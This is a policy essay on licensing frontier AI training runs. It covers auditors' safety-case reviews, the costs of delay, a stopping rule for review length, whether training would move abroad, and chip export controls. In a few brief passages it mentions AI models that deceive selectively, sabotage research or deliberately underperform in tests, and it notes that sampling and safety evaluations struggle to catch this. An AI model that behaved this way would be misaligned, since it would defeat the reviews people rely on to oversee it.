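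People could check a random sample of the AI's conclusions. If they rechecked 60 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the conclusions were wrong. That would be good enough for routine document checks, but it would offer little protection against one crucial mistake, and even less against a model that chooses carefully where to deceive.

### A stamp of approval

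More staff and time help only if reviewers know how to judge what they are reviewing. Westover (2026) argues that they currently don't. The essay, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog and criticises plans that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

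One criticism of such plans is that they act too late, because somebody may steal a model, or the methods behind it, before the company asks to deploy anything. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work. A training licence partly addresses this problem, because the authority can demand good security before the model exists.

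Westover's other main argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. This applies fully to training licences. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

METR's experience supports some of this. METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence from its study at Anthropic. Its reviews of Opus 4.6 also relied on evidence from after the model's release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk of sabotage was low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a training application would not have that kind of evidence,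 because the run would not have started.

A reviewer can reject a developer's argument and still accept its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because later tests and the lack of reports of such automation supported it.

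A later disagreement was closer to a real decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and Anthropic had released two more Opus models in the meantime.

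Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill also have reasons to be gentle. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed four developers and let each withdraw silently at any point before the developer approved the release of its private information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A law could end silent withdrawal, but reviewers would still want to stay on good terms with people they will meet again in four months.

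A better reply to Westover is that finding a fault is easier than proving safety. Barrett and colleagues needed only one good counterexample to damage a central assumption in DeepMind's case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that writing out the whole safety case helps developers and outsiders spot its weaknesses. A review could therefore stop some bad applications even if it could not certify the good ones. An approval would then mean only that the reviewers had found no sufficient reason to refuse, and the authority would have to keep saying so, because companies would advertise it as much more than that.

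The methods may also improve with use. UK AISI lists open problems such as how to measure confidence in an argument and whether a model might deliberately do badly in tests. It is optimistic that many of them can be solved by drafting safety cases for particular systems and turning those into templates. This is plausible, but it doesn't help the authority with its first few applications, which might include the most dangerous ones.

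The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody could make a convincing case for a dangerous model, the authority would have to refuse every one, which would amount to a ban until the methods improved. Westover worries that officials would not refuse, with several companies waiting, a foreign rival catching up and no clear standard to point to. Drug approvals bunched up just before FDA deadlines even though the standards there are much clearer, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

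For these reasons Westover prefers limits that require less judgement, such as barring companies from doing AI research with models made in the last six months, or capping the computing power they use for that research. Auditors could not easily favour one company over another under such limits, but harmless work would be held back along with dangerous work.

An authority could combine a fixed limit on pace with a licence that covered only what reviewers can already judge fairly well, mainly security. That review would leave out the forecast and the safety plan. Using the middle figures, it would take ten weeks, or seven if the authority did not have to consult other governments, and would need about 28 reviewer-weeks instead of 60.

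## What does a month of delay cost, and who pays?

Delaying a training run by a month usually costs the developer much less than a month's revenue, and competitors gain some of what it loses. The public's loss depends on how much better the delayed model would be than the ones people already use. Adding these losses together overstates the cost of delay.

### The developer's losses

Suppose a developer sells $5 billion of AI services a month, and a new model would raise sales by 10%. If a review postpones the training run by a month, the developer keeps selling its existing models and loses only the extra $500 million in sales. Its profit falls by less, because serving the extra customers would have required more spending on computing power. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any developer that already has a model on sale.

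How long the loss lasts depends on whether the next model is also late. If a developer releases a base model every six months and one is a month late, but its successor arrives on time, the late model is the developer's best product for five months instead of six. If the successor is also a month late, the whole product line stays a month behind. A licence that delayed every training run by a month would lengthen the cycle from six months to seven, so the developer would train about five base models in three years instead of six.

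Some customers may also move to a competitor and stay there. That hurts the developer, but the competitor gains most of what the developer loses, so a government weighing the public interest should count only the difference. If all the leading developers face similar delays, few customers have a reason to switch. Falling behind foreign developers is a separate problem, because they may not face the same rules.

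Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, and that a company that has fallen behind is less able to do so. If he is right, a lost lead affects more than the company that loses it. He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His argument about influence is convenient for a company that wants to lead, and it is hard to test.

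### Why idle chips overstate the loss

If a cluster of 100,000 chips sits idle for 30 days while its developer waits for permission to train, and each chip would rent for $3 an hour, the delay costs $216 million. A developer that owns its chips can instead measure the loss by depreciation. If the chips cost $6 billion and become obsolete over five years, they lose about $100 million in value each month. These are two measures of the same loss, so adding them would count it twice.

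Both assume that the chips sit idle. In practice, the developer could use them to answer customers' requests, post-train an existing model, run smaller experiments or test safety. The loss is the difference between the chips' value in the training run and their value in the next best use. If the next best use is worth 80% as much, the $216 million falls to about $43 million.

Developers could move many of their chips to other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. They propose moving much of the first share to the second, raising it to 51%. The percentages are illustrative, but a developer that has to ration customers' access could sell the extra capacity quickly.

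Some developers would find it harder to sell an idle training cluster's time to customers. Engineers connect the chips in a training cluster so that they can work together on one enormous task, and customers' requests don't need those connections. Customers may not want that much more capacity at the current price, and a developer that learns the length of a delay only as it happens can't sell the time in advance. A firm decision date therefore reduces the cost of a delay even if the delay is no shorter.

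How the developer uses its chips during the delay also affects how much the delay slows AI progress. Chips that serve customers earn money but don't speed up research, except through any customer data the developer trains on. If the developer uses the chips for experiments instead, it loses little time, because what it learns improves the postponed run.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a third use of computing, safety research, and asks whether customers or capability research should give up computing for it. In this economic model, taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline case, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance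 of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

If that is right, most of the safety gain comes from the extra computing, which makes service scarcer for customers, and very little comes from the delay. The result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, a rate Gan had to assume.

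### What late drugs cost

When something useful arrives late, the public goes without its benefits for longer. Economists have tried to measure this loss for drugs, where there are decades of sales and safety records.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the 1962 law that made drug companies prove their products worked. Companies introduced about 40 new substances a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the pre-law relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He then used sales to estimate how much the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10%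 on all drug purchases.

Peltzman's estimate relies on sales, which are a poor guide to a drug's value when patients can't tell whether it works, and that problem was the reason for the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law, although the decline there was smaller. Some of the American decline probably had other causes, such as companies running out of easy discoveries. Most of the loss Peltzman estimated comes from drugs that never appeared, so it mainly measures the effect of demanding more evidence rather than of reviewing it slowly.

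In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated what patients and companies gained when drug reviews became faster under the 1992 user fee law and its renewal. They put the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for patients. At about $100,000 per life-year, the total was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that later left the market for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times that limit.

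This is the best evidence that slow reviews can do more harm than they prevent, but it has gaps. If Carpenter and his colleagues were right that extra staff, rather than the law, sped up reviews, the added speed may still have been worth billions, but the law deserves less credit for it. The harm estimate also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

The method is hard to apply to AI. A patient whose disease has no treatment must wait for a new drug, whereas someone waiting for the next AI model can use the current one. A month's delay therefore deprives the public of one month of the new model's advantage over the current one, which could be small for writing emails and large for medical research. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to weigh against the gains from earlier access, as there was of withdrawn drugs.

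### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic chose to move the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and according to Lotz he said the company would wait longer if it needed to. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Part of what Anthropic gives up is therefore the research those employees would otherwise have done.

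Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the LessWrong user Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another user replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing when Anthropic could otherwise have started pretraining again. An authority measuring the delay caused by its own reviews would have the same difficulty.

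Anthropic made another commitment at the same time. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long each measure would delay more advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days for the six-week delay, and thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effects of the waiting periods are much larger. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence.

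| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

### Why six weeks become three days

When a company postpones one training run from November to January, the delay happens only once, and its researchers keep working with the same AI assistants as before and chips they can use for experiments. By January they may know how to train a better model than they could have trained in November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

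A waiting period affects the tools researchers use. If each new model has to wait 60 days, researchers spend those days with an older, less useful assistant. The next model then arrives later and has to wait 60 days itself. These delays compound, so a 60-day wait could postpone superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

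The effect is still only a few months because the older assistant is not much worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had earlier hoped for an extra year or two, which his proposal would not provide. Limiting the computing used for research might come closer to that. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

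elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a rule about which models researchers may use has more effect in the long run.

All these figures depend on strong assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The forecasts also start from a very fast baseline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

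The assumption about how quickly AI improves at research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, matters more than any of the delays in the table. The AI Futures model assumes fast improvement. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI learns much more slowly to judge whether a good test result will be valuable in the real world. This moved the date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. Because changing this one input moves the date by 20 months and nobody knows its true value, the estimates are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

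A licensing review that postpones a training run has the same effect as Anthropic's delay, except that it happens with every run. The total slowdown would be more than two or three days, but research would continue during each review. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that progress can catch up after a restriction ends if developers can suddenly use everything they accumulated in the meantime. A review of a month or two is therefore a poor way to slow AI down. If a government wants to do that, a rule on research use would slow AI more per week of waiting and leave the chips free for training.

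annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, separates the two for similar reasons. In this proposal, a company could use a new version of a model only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, but could continue training in the meantime. If the wait also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

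Anthropic's delay had benefits beyond the two or three days. If the company spends six weeks making its weights harder to steal, its next model is better protected from the first day, even if superintelligence arrives on almost the same date. A licence review can have the same benefit, and its value lies mainly in the problems that reviewers find and the developer fixes.

### When to stop reviewing

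A review should continue as long as another month reduces expected harm by more than the delay costs. Expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

Let p be the chance that the run causes a disaster if it starts without review, H the damage, and c the cost of each month of delay. Suppose that review reduces the chance at a steady rate k, so that after t months it is p × e^(−kt). The next month is then worth its cost until

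k × p × H × e^(−kt) = c

which gives a best length of

t = (1/k) × ln(kpH / c)

A hypothetical training run with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected harm of $100 billion. If each month of review multiplies the remaining risk by e^(−0.5), a cut of about 39%, the first month removes $39 billion of expected harm, the second $24 billion, the third $14 billion, the fourth $9 billion and the fifth $5 billion. If delay costs $5 billion a month, the fifth month removes only slightly more expected harm than it costs, and the sum of expected harm and delay cost is lowest with a review of 4.6 months. If delay costs $10 billion a month, the sum is lowest at 3.2 months.

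The following table changes one input at a time from the $5 billion case.

| Change | Best length of review |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 months |
| Delay costs $1 billion a month | 7.8 months |
| Delay costs $10 billion a month | 3.2 months |
| Chance of disaster is 2% | 6.0 months |
| Chance of disaster is 0.1% | 0 |
| Damage is $100 trillion | 9.2 months |
| Review removes 63% of the remaining risk each month | 3.0 months |
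| Review removes 22% a month | 6.4 months |
| Review removes 5% a month | 0 |
| Reviewers can't affect half of the risk | 3.2 months |

Doubling the cost of delay, or halving the damage, shortens the recommended review by only 1.4 months, so an authority could be wrong about the cost by a factor of two and still choose a reasonable deadline.

Reviews should last longest, about 7.4 months, when reviewers are mediocre and remove around 13% of the remaining risk each month. Good reviewers finish earlier because they soon remove most of the risk, and very poor ones should not delay the run at all because they remove too little to justify the wait. A long review can therefore be a sign that the review methods need work.

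There is little evidence about how fast risk actually falls during review. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report cut its list of significant issues from six to three in ten weeks. If risk fell in proportion to that list, it would fall by about 26% a month, and the best review length would be about six months. But the number of open issues is a crude measure of danger, because one issue may matter more than all the others. Assuming a steady decline is also a simplification, since about six weeks of the twelve-week review estimated earlier go to the completeness check, the consultation and the written decision, when reviewers learn little.

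The formula also has to count only the delay a review causes, which can be shorter than the review itself. If the developer files three months early, a 4.6-month review causes only 1.6 months of delay, which on these figures costs $8 billion instead of $23 billion. The best total length stays the same, because the last month of review still adds a month of delay and has to be worth that cost. But if a developer files six months early, reviewers might as well use all six, since a review of that length causes no delay.

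Once the review ends, the authority still has to decide whether to allow the run. In the basic example, the review should stop after 4.6 months, when $10 billion of expected harm remains. If the reviewers could affect only half the risk, it should stop after 3.2 months, with about $60 billion of expected harm remaining. The authority should then refuse the run if its benefits are worth less than that.

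### Is delay a cost at all?

The formula counts each month of delay as a loss. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier warnings about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

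He calculates the best time to launch superintelligence for people who are alive now. They have an average of 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. His basic formula is similar to the stopping rule above, with deaths during the wait taking the place of dollars:

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch depends on the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, how fast safety work reduces that chance, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. According to the paper's tables, if the chance is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is 8.1 months. If safety work halves the chance each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If the chance is 1%, launching at once is best unless safety progress is extraordinarily fast.

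So even this argument often favours some delay. Bostrom doubts the value of delaying early. He expects safety work to be most productive just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and recommends moving quickly up to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A training licence makes developers wait before the system exists. Defenders of such licences could reply that a finished model is already at risk of theft, and that each model gives researchers a real system to study before the next run.

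Bostrom also lists ways pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, regulation may produce paperwork instead of safety, and a temporary halt may become permanent. He thinks that letting developers proceed once they meet safety standards could in theory be better than a ban, but that governments would struggle to write sensible criteria.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what people want. Few people would accept a substantial risk of being killed soon for a chance to live for a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of humanity should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his results don't by themselves support a policy. But leaving out future people matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent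 them from ever living.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the argument about the sick more directly. It recommends brain preservation as a better bet for them than a superintelligence that would probably turn against people. It adds that nobody seems to have asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

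If superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, the modelled delay of two to three days would lead to 340,000 to 510,000 deaths, and the modelled delay of 126 days to about 21 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the shorter delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. The longer one would have to reduce it by about 0.27 points. These figures overstate the deaths caused by delay, since treatments take time to develop and distribute, and they leave out people born later. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% could easily believe that four months of work would lower it by 0.27 points, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% could not, because the whole risk is smaller than that.

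Others want regulation mainly for the extra time it would provide. Lifland and colleagues cite an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland himself wants many years of slowdown, because he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Some who favour pacing also think its drawbacks would be small. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could accept them because it has about nine times China's AI computing power.

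Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time matters even if AI does most of the safety research, because each generation of AI needs enough work on it before the next one arrives. He adds that if humanity needs a slowdown to survive in some possible futures, refusing to prepare for a slowdown means accepting that humanity dies in those futures. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is giving his own views. He accepts that delay has costs for people alive today, and wants governments at least to build the ability to restrain AI development so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse.

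His doubts are mostly practical. Stopping all progress is easier than approving some of it, because approval would probably require giving international reviewers access to secret algorithms. International restraint could also concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. These problems apply more to a training licence than to a simple halt, since a licence is meant to let some runs proceed.

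Much of the disagreement is about the value of c. For Bostrom, it includes the people who die while they wait. For Lifland, a month of delay may do more good than harm, which would make c negative. The stopping rule would then give no point at which to stop, because every extra month would help whether or not the reviewers learned anything. Officials who thought this way would have a reason to work slowly and keep asking questions, and developers couldn't tell whether a delay was about their application. A government that wants AI to arrive later should openly set a waiting period or a cap, and let the reviewers finish as soon as they have nothing useful left to learn.

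## Would delay push training outside the regime?

Licence review delays only the training runs that need a licence. Developers could avoid a long review by training in a country that doesn't require one. Those already based in such a country would gain on competitors that had to wait. Developers that stayed under the licensing regime could also shift effort to work that needs no licence, such as smaller runs or post-training.

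Governments can't use the same measures against every way of moving training outside the regime. Chip export controls, for instance, can make it hard to train abroad, but they don't affect how much post-training a company does at home.

### When moving pays

A developer gains by moving its training abroad if

runs affected × months of delay per run × cost of each month > cost of moving + value of any markets, chips or staff it loses

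The example below uses the previous section's developer, which lost $500 million in sales for each month a new model was late. All the figures except the rental price are assumptions.

- The review affects six runs, two a year for three years.
- The developer sells $5 billion of services a month and keeps half of that after paying to serve its customers. A month of delay therefore costs it $250 million.
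- Each run uses 100,000 chips for four months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip as $7.19 an hour in late November, so renting abroad costs about $2.1 billion per run. The developer's own chips meanwhile do other work worth 80% as much, which brings the net cost of all six runs down to $2.5 billion.
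- Setting up abroad costs another $1.5 billion.

| | One-month delay per run | Six-month delay per run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from staying | $1.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Loss from moving, if the developer can still sell everywhere | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loss from moving, if it loses markets that make up 40% of its sales | $40 billion | $40 billion |

If the developer can still sell everywhere after moving its training outside the regime, moving pays once the delay exceeds 2.7 months per run. If moving would lose it 40% of its sales, it does better to stay, even with a six-month delay. A loss of about 6% would be enough to make staying the better choice.

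The table assumes that each run is late by the same amount. If delays accumulate, so that a one-month delay per run makes the second run two months late and the sixth run six months late, the total cost is $5.25 billion and moving would save the developer money. The developer would then accept only about three weeks of delay per run. But a six-month delay would still cost it less than losing 40% of its sales. The decision therefore depends much more on whether an unlicensed model can be sold in the regime's markets than on the exact length of the review.

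### Drug trials, medical devices and factories

Small American biotechnology companies often run their first human trials in Australia. An ethics committee approves the trial, and the company only has to notify the regulator. The Australian government also refunds up to 43.5% of research spending for companies with annual turnover below A$20 million. The FDA takes only 30 days to review a first trial, so review time alone can't explain why companies go to Australia. The FDA also asks for more documents, and the refund may matter more than the paperwork or the review time. After the trial, the company submits its data to the FDA because it wants to sell the drug in the United States.

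Chinese regulators once took well over a year to approve a clinical trial. Since 2018, companies have been able to start if the regulator doesn't object within 60 working days. The data company GlobalData counted more than 7,100 trials registered in China in 2024, against about 6,000 in the United States. Many of these were Chinese companies' own trials, which also benefited from low costs and large numbers of patients. DealForma, which tracks drug deals, found that nearly 30% of big drug companies' deals with at least $50 million upfront in 2024 were with Chinese companies, up from none in 2019. China could therefore gain ground without many American companies moving there.

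Medical device companies can quickly change where they launch first. In a 2010 survey of more than 200 American device companies, Makower, Meer and Denend found that a high-risk device took an average of 54 months from first contact with the regulator to approval in the United States, and 11 months in Europe. American patients got new devices about two years later than patients elsewhere. Europe later tightened its rules, partly because a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. By 2022, according to a survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, certification under the new rules took 13 to 18 months, and about half of manufacturers were making Europe a lower priority for first launches or planned to. Both surveys relied on companies that wanted lighter regulation, but the first survey's results favored Europe and the second's did not, which makes it less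 likely that the companies simply preferred one place.

Economists have found that strict environmental rules drive some factories abroad, but the effect is usually modest. Levinson and Taylor (2008) compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, and found that imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in those where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals covered by tighter clean air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

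Pollution control adds only a few per cent to most manufacturers' costs, so few have reason to abandon a working factory. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that industries that can move easily respond more strongly to these costs. AI training is easy to move in some ways, since a developer can send a finished model anywhere over the internet, and a six-month delay could burden a developer much more than a smoke filter burdens a factory.

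### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers have already moved a lot of training to other countries. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips elsewhere. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that selling remote computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

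Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Many Chinese companies train models abroad and then run them in China, where weaker chips are enough. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* reports that contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts at the latest count. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of training on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

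These companies went abroad to get chips, not to escape a review. Still, their experience suggests that moving training abroad can be easy. Their engineers could stay in China and send the work to Malaysia over the internet, which was legal in most cases.

The United States closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, four years after the first chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule applies worldwide. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence.

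"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster in the example above. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a run between them.

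It is too early to know how well the rule works. Moonshot had approached European cloud companies for access to Nvidia chips shortly before it took effect, as Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reports. Some Chinese developers are also moving the early phases of training onto Chinese chips, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

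For a training licence, the most useful feature of the rule is that it depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the chips are. A law could require an American developer to get a licence wherever it trained. The developer would then have to move its headquarters to avoid this requirement, and lawmakers could make that difficult. American tax law, for example, still treats a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of it.

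If a training licence depended on where the chips were, the November rule might even make it easier for American developers to move training abroad. The rule requires export licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if the exporter files reports. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

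### Chips, power and model weights

A developer that wanted to leave both the United States and China would have access to few chips. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Why America Wins* that, as of 2024, the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. It expected little change through 2027. The United States can also cut off the supply of new chips, because its export rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A licensing regime would therefore have a lot of leverage over most of the world's developers if it included the United States, and very little if it didn't.

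Power and sites are also concentrated, though less so. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates data centre capacity for the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14, and Latin America about 2. These figures include ordinary data centres, most of which are used for other work. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 of them would draw 200 megawatts, which many countries could supply. But the largest American sites need a gigawatt or more, and two such sites would take up most of Johor's contracted capacity.

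An American developer that moved would also want to take its existing models along, to generate training data and help with research. The US government briefly had a rule against that. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the framework, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights. Officials can still act against a particular model, as they did against Fable 5 in June, but without a standing rule it is harder to act before a developer moves the weights.

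### A licence as the price of selling

In the relocation example, the threat of losing customers was a much stronger deterrent than the cost of moving. A government can make that threat by letting companies sell a model only if its training was licensed, wherever it took place. Drug regulation works this way. A company can test its drug in Australia, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans.

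Companies may respond to regulation by delaying or withholding a product, as some have in the European Union. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU five months after their American launch and blamed EU competition law for the delay. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. None of these companies had to move any training, because the rules applied to products on the European market. Google and Apple did eventually launch their products, which suggests that they valued the EU market enough to accept some trouble, but not enough to hurry.

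*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this pressure to whole countries. An International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation met agreed minimum standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these penalties into its own law. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to cooperate, but under this arrangement punishment would be the default unless they cooperated to prevent it.

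National regulators, rather than the organisation, would judge individual training runs, partly because countries with leading developers would be reluctant to show their secrets to foreigners. This would also cut the middle estimate for a review from twelve weeks to nine, by removing the three weeks assumed for consulting other governments. But a certified country could attract developers by approving runs quickly and carelessly, so the organisation would have to examine each country's past decisions as well as its laws.

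Certifying countries can have large economic effects. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the bodies Trager and colleagues base their proposal on, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that being put on the list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

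The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, used trade limits more directly. From 1990, members could not import the main chemicals from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export those chemicals to non-members, or import from them listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member that followed the treaty's limits could get an exemption. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined. The trade limits were only part of the reason, because poorer countries also received money and extra time, and companies had developed substitutes.

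The treaty's members also considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993, they decided that this was not feasible. A ban on goods whose makers had used unlicensed AI would have the same problem, since a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a car. A narrower ban on selling access to unlicensed models would be easier to enforce, because a few large companies provide most of that access. Governments would find it harder to restrict published weights, which anyone can download.

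A single country can also use trade restrictions against other countries that help developers evade its rules. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on their chips.

### Smaller runs and more post-training

A developer may be able to avoid a licence without relocating. If the law covered only pretraining runs above a compute threshold, the developer could put more compute into post-training or keep each run just below the threshold. Many French companies similarly stay at 49 employees, because a long list of legal obligations begins at 50.

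The Business Times describes a recent case of a company getting more out of an old base model. The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November, but it fell behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three to four times that size. Z.AI has an interest in making this claim, but if a developer can improve an existing model this way when it lacks computing power, it could also do so when it lacks a licence.

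Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only two to three days, since the company's other research continues while pretraining is on hold. This estimate supports the same conclusion.

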